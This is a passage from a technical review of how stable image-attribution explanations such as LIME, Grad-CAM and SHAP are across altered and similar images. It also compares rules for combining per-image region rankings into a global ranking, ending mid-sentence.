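However, Kamath and colleagues prove that widening the tolerance can never lower the agreement, so the higher scores alone don't show that the explanations were stable all along. A tolerance of three pixels in every direction gives each top pixel a 7 × 7 square, or 49 pixels. If 1,000 top pixels were widely scattered, their squares could cover 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and nearly any other heatmap would match. Real top pixels cluster, so the coverage is usually smaller, but the spread-out selection increases it. The scores would be much easier to interpret alongside the score for two unrelated heatmaps.

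Kamath and colleagues also asked people to compare the heatmaps of original and altered flower photographs, and report that 70% of the responses agreed with the tolerant measure and 30% with the exact one. The way they sorted the responses weakens this evidence, because a person who saw a clear difference between the maps could still be counted as supporting the tolerant measure. A response counted for that measure if the person found the maps the same, found them different but both relatable to the image, or preferred the altered photograph's map. It counted for the exact measure only if the person preferred the original photograph's map.

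The basic objection still seems right, and it matters a lot for rankings of regions. When the highest scores move around inside the eyes, the total for the eyes stays about the same, so a ranking of face regions already has the tolerance for small shifts that these measures add. FASS and the medical study both compare heatmaps at the pixel level, so their low scores for methods like Integrated Gradients may overstate how much a ranking of regions would change. A shift across a border, say from the eyes to the eyebrows, would still change the ranking, and small regions are more exposed to this because they have more border relative to their size.

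### LIME's randomness on an unchanged image

In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured how much LIME's explanations vary from run to run by explaining each of 100 ImageNet photographs ten times. They kept the superpixels fixed and changed only which ones were randomly hidden. They compared the runs' rankings of the ten superpixels with the highest average scores, ignoring signs.

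Ordinary LIME had an average Kendall's W of 0.889. With ten rankings, this corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. Ten unrelated rankings would have a W of about 0.1. The rankings agreed well, but the test is fairly easy because it leaves out the weaker superpixels, where near ties are likely, and any differences in how the image is divided into superpixels.

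The same test covered two versions of LIME that fill hidden superpixels with realistic content instead of a flat colour. LIME-G, which uses an older image-filling model, had a W of 0.723. LILI, which Lindl and colleagues introduce, uses a newer model and had a W of 0.852. They suspect that the filling adds variation because the content painted into one superpixel depends on which others are hidden.

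LILI was less stable than LIME but did better on a test of explanation quality, which measures how confidently the network still recognises the object when the image is cropped to the highlighted area. Choosing between the two on stability alone would therefore favour LIME, despite its worse result on this test.

In the GLIME paper, Tan and colleagues attribute the randomness to LIME's weighting. A typical masked copy has lost about half of its superpixels and is far from the original. If the weighting strongly favours nearby copies, most copies have almost no effect on the fit. The penalty that keeps the fitted coefficients small then dominates, and the few copies with substantial weight largely determine the ranking. GLIME builds the weighting into the sampling by drawing nearby copies more often and counting every copy equally, so the scores stabilise with fewer copies.

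SLICE is another stabilised version of LIME. Before the final fit, it removes superpixels whose scores switch between positive and negative from run to run. It hides the others with an adjustable blur instead of a flat colour.

These remedies reduce the noise in each explanation, but they can't make two images' explanations agree if the model treats the images differently. Run-to-run noise seems too small to explain all of LIME's poor result in FASS, where the Spearman correlation was 0.16. That correlation isn't directly comparable with the run-to-run figure, though, because FASS ranks every pixel value and the superpixels can change when the image does. Repeating LIME on the unchanged image first would show how much disagreement to expect from chance.

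### Does stability belong to the model, the method or both?

Elangovan and Ting (2026) claim in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* that stability results hold only for the attribution method tested. They took three networks that classify chest X-rays and compared each network's heatmaps for the same, unaltered X-ray before and after fine-tuning, the stage of training that adjusts the network's earlier layers to the new task. They used only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times.

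They made the heatmaps with Grad-CAM++ and with LayerCAM, a relative that weights each position separately. Their main measure is the overlap between the highlighted areas, but they also report the correlation between the heatmaps:

| Network | LayerCAM, overlap | Grad-CAM++, overlap | LayerCAM, correlation | Grad-CAM++, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
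| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

On overlap, InceptionV3 ranks first and DenseNet201 second with LayerCAM, and the two swap places with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 ranks last with both methods, so the order is not completely reversed, although Elangovan and Ting describe it that way. On correlation, ResNet50V2 ranks first with both methods. The choice of measure therefore changes the order of the networks at least as much as the choice of method does, but the phrase "model–method pair" omits the measure.

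The experiment also measured a different kind of stability, because it changed the model rather than the images. The studies that altered images support the claim better. In the medical study, Grad-CAM++ did better than SmoothGrad on one network and worse on another. Kamath and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained to resist deliberately misleading images. With random noise, this training lowered the exact overlap for plain gradients from 0.38 to 0.17 but raised it for DeepLIFT from 0.29 to 0.56. Neither the model nor the method alone could account for these opposite effects.

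FASS suggests that the choice of explanation method affects stability more than the choice of network. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report an average gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on their combined score, but networks using the same method differ by at most 0.09. Their figures for individual networks need checking, because the lowest Grad-CAM score they give for any network on ImageNet is 0.79, yet the average they give for all four is 0.72.

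The claim seems right as a rule for reporting results, though it doesn't show how much the model and the method each contribute. A good score for Grad-CAM on ImageNet photographs is weak evidence about KernelSHAP rankings of face regions, which would need their own test.

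## Do different images that look alike get the same explanation?

Tests on altered copies compare a photograph only with versions of itself, so they can't show whether two separate photographs of similar things get similar explanations. Such photographs might show two birds of one species in the same pose, or two different people in portraits that line up almost exactly.

A researcher who shifts or rotates an image can move its heatmap to match, but no such rule connects two separate photographs. *Less is More* (2024), which tries to summarise what a network uses across a class, gives the example of a white patch on a bird's wing. Two attributions that pick out the patch should count as the same whichever way the birds face.

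The model may also use different evidence in the two photographs. If one bird's wing is hidden, the model has to recognise that bird by other features, and a faithful explanation will reflect that. Low agreement could therefore come from a poor attribution method, badly aligned regions, or a real difference in what the model used.

### When should two photographs get the same explanation?

It is reasonable to expect the explanations of two similar photographs to agree when four conditions hold, though each condition has hard cases: the model makes the same prediction for both photographs, their regions line up, the photographs are close in the model's internal representation as well as to the eye, and the regions' scores have clear gaps between them.

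Suppose a model assigns "dog" a probability of 0.95 for two photographs that are nearly identical, except that one has a watermark. If watermarks often accompanied dogs in the training data, the model may rely on the watermark in one photograph and on the dog's head in the other. Good explanations of the two predictions would differ, even though the predictions are the same. A stability test would wrongly penalize the explanation method for this difference.

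A stricter definition of similarity doesn't remove the problem. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025), a proposal for evaluating attribution methods, calls two inputs similar if the distance between the images and the difference in their raw scores for the predicted class are each below a set limit. The dog photograph and a copy with a faint watermark could meet both limits, but two separate photographs of dogs would rarely meet the distance limit.

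Named regions can be matched across images even when their positions differ, but matched regions may not show the same thing. In the earlier example of a portrait with sunglasses, the region called "eyes" still matches the eyes in other portraits, but it shows sunglasses.

Measuring similarity in the model's representation should help, because it depends on the features the model extracts from the images. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey of methods that explain predictions with similar examples, notes that distances between raw inputs describe the data rather than the model. But the choice of layer matters. A network could produce the same "dog" signal from a dog's head in one photograph and a watermark in another, so the two photographs would have nearly the same values in the layer just before the output. An earlier layer would probably separate them, but it would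 also separate photographs that differ in ways that don't affect the prediction.

The survey also covers a method that looks for neighbours with similar attributions. This method can't test whether similar images get similar explanations, because it selects pairs whose attributions already agree.

Small changes in scores don't reorder regions whose scores are far apart. If no region's score changes by more than 0.05 between two photographs, any two regions whose scores differ by more than 0.10 in one photograph keep the same order in the other. Regions with closer scores can swap places.

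A wide gap between two scores doesn't mean their order is stable if the scores can jump. In the earlier example of a model that returns the larger of two inputs, the gradient always gives one input all the credit, so the gap is as wide as possible even when a tiny change in the inputs reverses the order. With a baseline of zero, the Shapley values for inputs of 0.51 and 0.50 would be 0.26 and 0.25, which shows the near tie.

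Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched for several explanations of each image and found that many images have more than one small area that explains the classification. If either the ears or the muzzle is enough for the classification "fox", a method that reports only one of them may choose the ears in one photograph and the muzzle in another, giving two correct explanations with nothing in common.

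### What have studies of similar images found?

Studies that measure whether explanations agree across different photographs are hard to find. This is a serious gap, because people often assume such agreement when they argue for a global explanation.

Neighbouring video frames should be the easiest case. Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, made videos from still photographs by adding an impression of depth and slowly zooming in and out over 150 frames. The scale changes by less than 1% from one frame to the next. For every frame, they explained the class predicted for the first frame, then calculated the Spearman correlation between heatmaps for five pairs of neighbouring frames per video.

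For Grad-CAM, the average correlation was 0.96 on ResNet-50 and 0.97 on the transformer ViT-B/32. Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method, got 0.59 and 0.74. XGrad-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, got 0.96 on ResNet-50 but only 0.07 on ViT-B/32. However, all the frames in a video come from one photograph, so this is closer to another test on altered copies than to one on distinct images.

Real video would be a better test. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) proposes measuring the correlation between Grad-CAM maps of consecutive heart-ultrasound frames, the overlap between the top 20% of values in each map, and the movement of the heatmap's centre. *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences* (2025) also tracks overlap and movement, and adds a measure of how consistently an area stays highlighted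 over time. Good scores would be only weak evidence that similar images from different patients get similar explanations. They also wouldn't guarantee that the explanations for a video's first and last frames agree, because small changes between frames can add up.

Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) ran the closest direct test, using photographs of birds, in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*. They chose birds because birds appear in few poses, mostly perched or flying. They trained VGG-16, a convolutional network, to recognise 200 species with 73.0% accuracy. They showed people five correctly classified photographs of one species with their heatmaps, and asked them to rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the heatmaps highlighted the same or similar parts of the bird. Each survey had 24 questions and about 20 to 25 respondents.

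In another experiment, with 20 kinds of animals, people saw four heatmaps of the same image, one for each of the model's top four classes, and tried to pick the one for the correct class. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The results for four of the methods were:

| Method | Consistency across five birds (1 to 5) | Correct class picked |
|---|---|---|
| FullGrad | 4.51 | 23.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 3.82 | 22.2% |
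| Plain gradients | 3.79 | 31.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 3.22 | 43.9% |

FullGrad, which also uses gradients from the network's intermediate layers, looks almost perfectly consistent. But people did no better than chance at telling which of its heatmaps belonged to the correct class. This may be because FullGrad outlines the animal whichever class it is explaining. Its heatmaps would then look consistent across five birds without showing which part of the bird made the network choose the species. This is only a suspicion, because the two experiments used different animals and networks. Ratings for a mixture of species, or for an untrained network, would have helped to test it.

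Grad-CAM ranked last of the nine methods on consistency, although it was the most stable in FASS, the test with rotated, noisy and compressed copies. A person's rating and a correlation aren't directly comparable, but the contrast is a good reason not to assume that results from altered copies hold for distinct photographs.

*MACE* (2020) reports a smaller test of a method that explains a class through learned concepts, such as a part of an animal. Across ten fox photographs and five concepts, the numbers representing a concept were closer to those for the same concept in other photographs than to those for different concepts. This suggests that the method can find the same part in different photographs, but it doesn't show that the part contributed equally to each prediction.

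In *AttributionScanner*, Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024) reduced a network's representation to two dimensions, picked three images at random, and compared the Grad-CAM heatmaps of each image's nearest neighbours. The heatmaps weren't similar. This is weak evidence, because they checked only three cases, by eye, and reducing the representation to two dimensions can put images next to each other that weren't close in the original. The heatmaps may also have differed because the objects were in different positions. When Xuan and colleagues weighted the representation by the Grad-CAM scores, neighbours had more similar heatmaps, but this is partly to be expected because the heatmaps show those same scores.

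Xuan and colleagues' case study of celebrity portraits is more informative. A ResNet-50 distinguished gray hair from other hair with 98.03% accuracy. For some groups of portraits, Grad-CAM highlighted the hair, as it should. For others it highlighted the mouth or the background, and accuracy in one of the background groups was only 72.41%. The researchers formed the groups partly from the attributions, so the result shows that one accurate model can produce different explanations, but not how often two similar portraits get different ones.

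Images of one class can also differ in how strongly a model responds to them. In *Unpacking “Baby”*, Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025) put four photographs from two groups of the same class into a 2 × 2 mosaic and measured each group's share of the Grad-CAM scores, averaged over 25 mosaics for each pair of groups. Groups with a low share tended to have far fewer similar images in the training data. The share doesn't show which parts of the photographs mattered, so two groups could have very unequal shares but the same ranking of parts.

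### Can retraining the model answer the question?

Fel and colleagues avoid comparing different photographs. They train several networks and compare their explanations of the same photograph:

1. They divide the images at random into five equal parts, called folds, and train five networks, each on a different set of four folds.
2. They explain each image with the one network that didn't train on it and with the four that did.
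3. They calculate the distance between the first network's explanation and each of the others, as 1 minus the absolute value of the Spearman correlation.
4. They put the distance in one set if both networks classified the image correctly and in another if only one did. They ignore the pair if both were wrong.

Their generalizability score, MeGe, is 1 / (1 + the average distance in the first set). It is high when networks trained without an image produce similar explanations for it to networks trained with it. Their consistency score, ReCo, measures how well a single cut-off separates the two sets of distances, and 1 means perfect separation. ReCo assumes that when networks' predictions for an image differ, their explanations should differ too.

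RISE hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. On 50 ImageNet classes, it had a MeGe of 0.66 and a ReCo of 0.59, while SmoothGrad had 0.36 and 0.02. SmoothGrad's MeGe of 0.36 doesn't fit the published formula, which can't give a value below 0.5 if the distance is at most 1. Fel and colleagues presumably scaled the distance differently.

ReCo also depended on the type of network. On CIFAR-10, switching from ordinary networks to 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output never changes by more than their input does, raised SmoothGrad's ReCo from 0.15 to 0.90 but lowered Grad-CAM++'s from 0.49 to 0.24.

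This kind of stability doesn't guarantee that explanations of correctly classified images of one class will point to similar evidence, although Fel and colleagues claim that it "ensures" this. Networks might recognise pandas by their eyes in close-ups and by their black legs in full-length photographs. Random folds would contain both kinds of photograph, so all five networks could learn both rules. If they did, each photograph would get the same explanation from every network, and MeGe would be a perfect 1, but the explanation of a close-up would have nothing in common with that of a full-length photograph.

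The result does support the narrower claim that if an image's explanation stays similar when the image is left out of training, the network probably learned that evidence from other images rather than by memorising this one. Those other images could be a small minority of the class. Any two of the five networks share three quarters of their training images, which makes their explanations more likely to agree. *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel's 2024 thesis, describes the measure more modestly, as a way to identify the models with the best explanations.

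Agreement after retraining may also depend on what the networks have in common. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained ten versions of each of several architectures to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. Heatmaps for the same image were typically stable within an architecture, but agreement between architectures was generally weak, even when the architectures predicted about equally well. Re Depaolini and Hasson retrained only a small final part of each network, which probably helped versions of the same architecture agree.

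### What does averaging over similar images add?

If individual explanations are noisy, averaging them over similar inputs should give a steadier result. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *CohEx* by analogy with machine-learning methods that average many weak models. CohEx divides a dataset into groups and gives each group the average of its members' attributions. If the noise in the individual attributions is independent, averaging 100 of them cuts the noise to a tenth.

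But the average can be steady even when the explanations disagree. Suppose the eyes score 0.8 and the mouth 0.2 in half of 100 portraits, and the scores are reversed in the other half. The average is 0.5 for each region, which matches the scores of none of the portraits. Adding another portrait from the first half would move each average by only 0.003.

Meng and colleagues measure these two properties separately. Their importance stability is how much a group's average changes when one more sample joins. If the individual explanations stay fixed, this change shrinks as the group grows, however much the members disagree. Only their second measure, which they call generalizability, is evidence about agreement. Unlike Fel and colleagues' measure, it is the average squared distance between each member's explanation and the group's average. In the portrait example it is 0.18, and it would still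 be 0.18 with 10,000 portraits split the same way.

Their example, which uses invented tabular data about patients, shows that an average can hide differences between groups. Age matters more than family history overall, but both features matter for young patients with a strong family history, only age matters for young and middle-aged patients with a weak one, and neither matters much for older patients.

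A small spread within a group should be interpreted carefully because CohEx chooses its groups partly to make the spread small. It also recalculates each attribution using only the group's members as background data, which could make the attributions more alike. A fairer check would measure the spread on new images that weren't used to form the groups.

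## How are per-image rankings combined into one ranking?

Averaging, like any other rule for combining explanations, can give a stable result even when the explanations differ from image to image. Most alternatives to averaging come from voting theory. They treat each image as a voter that ranks the regions as candidates, and rank aggregation combines these rankings into one. The choice of rule matters because the same five photographs can produce three different orders under different rules.

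### The steps from photographs to a combined ranking

In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) apply the whole procedure to images. They use their method, OSCAR, to look for shortcuts in photographs and medical scans.

1. **Choose aligned regions.** They tried square blocks, superpixels, and, for brain scans, a standard atlas of 95 regions. They computed the superpixels only once, from the average edges of all the test images, so every image has the same ones. Blocks and shared superpixels line up only if the pictures do, as cropped faces roughly do.
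2. **Score each region in each image.** They take the mean of the pixel scores inside the region. With a sum, a large region such as the background could come first just because it has more pixels.
3. **Rank the regions within each image**, with 1 for the most important. Ties need a fixed rule.
4. **Combine the rankings.** They give each region its median rank across the images.
5. **Report the result and its uncertainty.** They draw 10,000 new sets of images from the test set, allowing repeats, and recompute the rankings each time to see how much their results vary.

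Researchers also use voting rules to merge the rankings that several explanation methods give for one input. Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) do this with tabular data in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*. They rank one input's features with LIME, SHAP and Anchors (which looks for conditions under which the prediction almost always stays the same). They then weight each method by its results on complexity, faithfulness and stability. In one version, they score a feature by dividing each method's weight by the square of the rank that method gave the feature, then adding the three results.

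Combining the three methods' rankings for one image still gives a local explanation, however well the methods agree. It makes sense to give more weight to a more trusted method, but images sampled to represent a population should normally count equally. An auditor could merge the rankings within each image and then across images, but should report the disagreement at each stage separately.

### Five rules and one example

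Suppose there are five portraits, and each portrait's scores have been converted to shares that add up to 1:

| Portraits | Eyes | Nose | Mouth | Per-image ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | eyes, nose, mouth |
| Two | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | nose, mouth, eyes |

In the formulas below, m is the number of images and n is the number of regions. The score of region j in image i is a(i, j), and its rank within that image is r(i, j).

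**Mean absolute attribution** involves no ranking until the end. It averages the sizes of a region's scores, ignoring signs:

M(j) = (1/m) × Σ |a(i, j)|, summed over the images i

The nose gets (3 × 0.35 + 2 × 0.50)/5, or 0.41. The mouth gets 0.31 and the eyes 0.28, so the order is nose, mouth, eyes. The eyes come last, although they rank first in three of the five portraits, because they lead by only 0.05 in those three and have a very small share in the other two. A region ranks high under this rule if its total share is high, whether that total comes from many images or a few.

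**The Borda count** gives a region one point for every region below it in each image:

B(j) = Σ (n − r(i, j)), summed over the images i

With three regions, first place is worth two points, second place one and last place none. The nose gets 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 points, the eyes get 3 × 2 = 6, and the mouth gets 2, so the order is nose, eyes, mouth. Averaging the ranks gives the same order, with 1.6 for the nose, 1.8 for the eyes and 2.6 for the mouth. The points rule favours regions that place well on every image, and the nose never comes below second.

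**Median rank** sorts a region's ranks and takes the middle one:

R(j) = median of r(1, j), …, r(m, j)

The eyes have ranks 1, 1, 1, 3 and 3, so their median is 1. The nose has a median of 2 and the mouth 3, so the combined ranking is eyes, nose, mouth. Any region that comes first in more than half of the images gets a median of 1, even if it comes last in all the others.

Medians can tie or nearly tie, so they are worth keeping alongside the order of the regions. Achara and colleagues point out that regions with medians of 39.5 and 40.5 are almost level, while regions with medians of 10 and 80 are far apart. They therefore compare models using the medians themselves, without converting them to ranks again.

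**Kemeny's ranking** is the order with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the images:

K(order) = Σ D(order, ranking of image i), summed over the images i

Here D is the number of pairs of regions that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The order eyes, nose, mouth matches the rankings for three portraits exactly. For each of the other two, it reverses two pairs, eyes and nose and eyes and mouth, so K is 2 + 2 = 4. Nose, eyes, mouth has a K of 5, and nose, mouth, eyes has a K of 6. The remaining three orders have higher values, so Kemeny's ranking is eyes, nose, mouth.

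Kemeny's ranking depends on how often one region ranks above another, regardless of how many places separate them. The eyes rank above the nose in three of the five portraits and above the mouth in three of the five. Majorities can also form a cycle, with the eyes above the nose in most portraits, the nose above the mouth in most, and the mouth above the eyes in most. Several orders may then tie for the lowest K. Kemeny's ranking also takes more computation than the other rules. Thirteen regions have more than six billion possible orders, so software needs a more efficient search than trying them all.

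**Top-k counting** records how often a region reaches the first k places:

T(j) = number of images in which r(i, j) ≤ k

With k = 1, the eyes get 3, the nose 2 and the mouth 0. With k = 2, the nose gets 5, the eyes 3 and the mouth 2, so the winner depends on k. The count also doesn't reflect the order within the top k, so first and second place count equally when k = 2.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020) use a refined version for text in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*. They explain a network that judges product reviews as positive or negative, and they rank the short phrases in each review. If a phrase reaches the top k in m reviews, its global score is:

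(s(r₁) + … + s(rₘ)) / (m + k)

The function s gives points for each rank r, using either 1/r or (k + 1 − r)/k, which falls in equal steps. The extra k in the score's denominator penalizes phrases that rarely reach the top k. With k = 5, a phrase that came first in one review and never reached the top five again scores 1/6, or 0.17, whereas a plain average of its points would be 1. A phrase with ranks 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 scores 0.40 with the first function and 0.46 with the second.

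The choice between the two functions can change which feature ranks first. For the five portraits with k = 3, equal steps give the nose 0.50 and the eyes 0.46, which matches the Borda order. With 1/r, the eyes get 0.46 and the nose 0.44. The order changes because second place is worth two thirds of first place with equal steps, but only half with 1/r. The portraits provide no basis for deciding which function is right.

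| Rule | Combined ranking |
|---|---|
| Mean absolute attribution | nose, mouth, eyes |
| Borda count | nose, eyes, mouth |
| Median rank | eyes, nose, mouth |
| Kemeny's ranking | eyes, nose, mouth |
| Top-1 count | eyes, nose, mouth |
| Top-2 count | nose, eyes, mouth |

If we choose the rule whose order agrees best with the individual images, the choice depends on how we measure agreement. The Kemeny order has the highest average Kendall's tau with the five portraits, 0.47 against 0.33 for the Borda order. The Borda order has the highest average Spearman correlation, 0.50 against 0.40 for the Kemeny order. The results differ because Kemeny's ranking minimises disagreements about the order of pairs, which tau counts, while ordering by average rank, as Borda does, minimises the squared rank differences that Spearman's correlation uses.

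The choice of rule should depend on the question. The mean is needed to find which region accounts for most of the attribution, and the top-1 count or the median rank to find which region usually comes first. It is probably best to choose the rule before seeing the results, since anyone who tries all of them can pick the order they like.

The combined ranking should also come with a measure of how closely the per-image rankings agree. Kendall's W for these five portraits is 0.28, and five unrelated rankings would average 0.20. A reader who saw only "eyes, nose, mouth" could not tell that the agreement was so weak.

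### What happens when a region is missing from some images?

Everything so far assumes that each region gets a score in each image. But a region may be missing from some images, for example because a hand covers the mouth or only some people wear glasses. LIME can also give a visible region a score of exactly zero, because Ribeiro and colleagues limit each explanation to a fixed number of features (ten in their image example).

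Ribeiro and colleagues met this problem when they designed SP-LIME, which chooses a small set of explanations for a person to read. ("SP" stands for "submodular pick", after the mathematical property that makes the selection method work.) It first gives each feature a global importance:

I(j) = √(Σ |w(i, j)|), summed over the inputs i

Here w(i, j) is the LIME weight of feature j in input i. "Why Should I Trust You?" defines this score for text, but it also works for aligned regions. The square root doesn't affect the order, so for the five portraits SP-LIME ranks the regions in the same order as the mean does, with scores of 1.43 for the nose, 1.24 for the mouth and 1.18 for the eyes.

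SP-LIME then picks explanations one at a time, each time choosing the one whose features add the most importance not already covered, until it reaches the number the person is willing to read. This is guaranteed to cover at least 63% of the importance that the best possible selection would cover. Because importance is the square root of a feature's total weight, a feature with four times the total weight adds only twice as much coverage.

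SP-LIME counts a feature as covered if any chosen explanation gives it a nonzero weight, however small. In the example, any one portrait covers all three regions, so adding a portrait of another kind doesn't increase coverage. The selection only helps if explanations leave out some regions, as explanations of text often leave out words.

In the text experiments, people chose the better of two classifiers more often with explanations selected by SP-LIME than with randomly selected ones. This supports the selection method but, as van der Linden and colleagues point out, doesn't directly test the importance scores.

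A missing region adds nothing to SP-LIME's sum. A region that appears in every image therefore has an advantage over one that appears in a few. Van der Linden and colleagues object to this for text, where words like "the" can rank high through sheer repetition. They propose dividing the total by the number of inputs in which the feature has a nonzero weight:

A(j) = Σ |w(i, j)| / (number of inputs with w(i, j) ≠ 0)

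Using this average means assuming that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. If a beak matters a lot for "duck" and hardly at all for "boat", photographs of ducks on boats will lower the beak's average.

Their other proposal lowers the importance of features that matter for many classes. They split a feature's importance by predicted class and calculate the entropy H, which is low when one class has nearly all the importance and high when many classes share it. They then multiply SP-LIME's importance by 1 − (H − Hmin)/(Hmax − Hmin), where Hmin and Hmax are the lowest and highest entropies of any feature, so the feature with the most evenly spread importance gets zero. This helps someone looking for features that distinguish classes, but it would be a bad rule for an auditor who wants to find a watermark that affects every class.

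Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020) also average over nonzero weights in *NormLime*, but they weight the average:

S(j) = (1/c(j)) × Σ |w(i, j)| × |w(i, j)| / (total of all |weights| in explanation i)

Here c(j) is the number of explanations in which feature j has a nonzero weight. The fraction is the feature's share of its explanation, so a weight counts for more if it dominates that explanation. For the five portraits, the nose gets 0.174, the mouth 0.102 and the eyes 0.100. The order is the same as for the mean, but the eyes are now almost level with the mouth because the multiplication gives more influence to their three larger shares.

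The two approaches can give opposite answers when a region is rare. Suppose 5 portraits out of 100 include glasses, which get a share of 0.60 each time, while the nose gets 0.10 in all 100:

| Rule | Glasses | Nose |
|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME | 1.73 | 3.16 |
| Average over nonzero weights | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| NormLIME | 0.36 | 0.01 |

Both answers are reasonable. The nose accounts for more of the attribution across the dataset, and the glasses matter more when someone wears them. An auditor looking for a rare shortcut would want the second answer, but a reader can't tell from a heading like "most important regions" which one they are getting.

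Averaging over nonzero weights also ignores why a weight is zero. The region may have been absent from the image, or it may have been present and LIME gave it no weight. NormLIME leaves out both cases, although the second is evidence that the region didn't matter. If 100 portraits showed glasses and LIME gave them weight in only one, NormLIME would score the glasses as if they had that weight in all 100. SP-LIME counts both cases as zero, which is fair for a visible region but debatable for an absent one. Recording which regions were visible in each image would solve this, because researchers could then average each region's weight over only the images that show it. The voting rules need the same record, since researchers must decide whether an absent region gets last place, no points, or an average over fewer images.

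Ahern and colleagues tested NormLIME on handwritten digits, where pixel positions line up fairly well because the digits are centred. They made one map per digit by averaging only over images that the network assigned to that digit. In a survey, 83 people chose the map they thought best showed what distinguishes each digit from the others. NormLIME got 939 votes, LIME 438, and two gradient methods 151 and 132.

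People may simply have preferred maps that looked like clear digits, whether or not the network used those pixels. The LIME maps also used a different formula from the one above. Ahern and colleagues describe SP-LIME's importance as the square root of the sum of squared weights, while Ribeiro and colleagues add up the absolute weights without squaring them.

In a second test, Ahern and colleagues deleted the lowest-ranked pixels from all the images and retrained the network. With NormLIME's ranking, they could delete half of the pixels without increasing the error. SHAP did equally well with half deleted, and both SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME once 60% or more were deleted. As the researchers explain, retraining measures how useful the pixels are for recognising digits, not how much the original network relied on them.

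### Should ranking come before or after combining?

The main argument for ranking features within each image before combining the results is that it limits the influence of images with very large scores. Zhao and colleagues make this argument about text, where adding up absolute SHAP values can let one huge score lift a phrase above others that matter in many more reviews. The same could happen with portraits. Suppose the eyes score 0.5 and the nose 0.4 in four portraits, and in a fifth the eyes score 1 and the nose 10. The nose has the higher mean, 2.3 compared with 0.6, because of that one portrait. If we rank the features in each portrait first, the eyes come out ahead because they rank above the nose in the other four.

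Achara and colleagues prove more generally that raising an image's scores without changing their order, such as by multiplying them all by 100, leaves the median ranks unchanged.

Ranking discards how far apart the scores were in each image. In the five-portrait example, the eyes lead the nose by 0.05 in three portraits and trail it by 0.40 in two, but each portrait counts equally. If the shares in the first three changed slightly, to 0.38 for the nose and 0.37 for the eyes, the nose would come first under every rule, even though its mean share would rise only from 0.41 to 0.43. Ranking before combining therefore limits the effect of extreme scores but makes the result more sensitive to near ties.

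Converting each image's scores to shares before averaging is a compromise between using raw scores and using ranks, and it deserves more attention. With m images, no image can add more than 1/m to a region's mean (0.005 for 200 images), and a narrow lead still counts for less than a wide one. Shares depend on how many regions an image has, which is a drawback. But they remove most of the danger from images with extreme scores, and that danger is the best reason for using ranks.

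Achara and colleagues normally rank the scores within each image, then take the median ranks across images. In an appendix, they compare this with averaging the scores over the dataset and ranking the averages, using Grad-CAM on two networks. Their main measure is the correlation between the combined rankings of the model they are testing and a model that predicts an attribute such as gender, controlling for the ranking of a model trained on balanced data. This correlation should fall as they add training images that break the link between the attribute and the correct answer.

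They prefer ranking first because it is more robust to variation in the raw scores. In the appendix they call the order a "design choice" that depends on the situation, but in the main text they say more firmly that combining first is "less informative". Their evidence is a graph and a few sentences, which is weak support for the firmer claim. They also rescaled every heatmap to sum to 1 before either procedure, so the comparison can't show how much ranking first helps with images whose scores are much larger overall.

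The comparison also changes two things at once, because one procedure uses medians and the other uses means. The five portraits show why this matters:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Combine shares, then rank | nose, mouth, eyes | eyes, nose, mouth |
| Rank, then combine | nose, eyes, mouth | eyes, nose, mouth |

In this example, ranking regions within each image before combining them makes no difference with medians, and with means it only swaps the eyes and the mouth, leaving the nose on top. The top region depends on whether the mean or the median is used, so a fair test of ranking before combining would keep that choice fixed. The test would take little extra work, because computing the attributions is the slow part and all four versions can use the same ones.

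## Why can stable local explanations still give an unreliable global ranking?

A combined ranking can be reliable in three senses. It can be repeatable, meaning that other images from the same population give the same order. It can stay the same when the aggregation rule changes, for instance from the Borda count to the median rank. It can also be faithful, meaning that the model depends most on the regions ranked highest.

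A method that gave every photograph the same scores, whatever the model, would produce a combined ranking that is repeatable and stays the same under a different combining rule but isn't faithful to the model. Conversely, if a model depended equally on the eyes and the nose, their order in the combined ranking would vary from sample to sample even if every local explanation were accurate.

Stable local explanations don't guarantee any of the three. A stability test compares explanations of similar images, but the global ranking combines rankings from images that may have little in common.

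### Mixed kinds of image

The five portraits used to compare the aggregation rules are an extreme case. Three of them rank the regions eyes, nose, mouth, and the other two rank them nose, mouth, eyes. Kendall's W is 1 within each kind of portrait, meaning perfect agreement, but only 0.28 across all five. W stays at 0.28 in a larger sample with the same proportions, such as 600 portraits of one kind and 400 of the other. That is far above the 0.001 that 1,000 unrelated rankings would average, so the rankings aren't random, even though they don't all share one order.

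The order of the eyes and the nose then depends on the mix. Let p be the share of portraits with the ranking eyes, nose, mouth. Under the Borda count, the eyes get two points in those portraits and none in the others, an average of 2p. The nose gets one point in those portraits and two in the others, an average of p + 2(1 − p), or 2 − p. The eyes are ahead when 2p is greater than 2 − p, which means p must exceed 2/3. The same calculation for the other rules gives:

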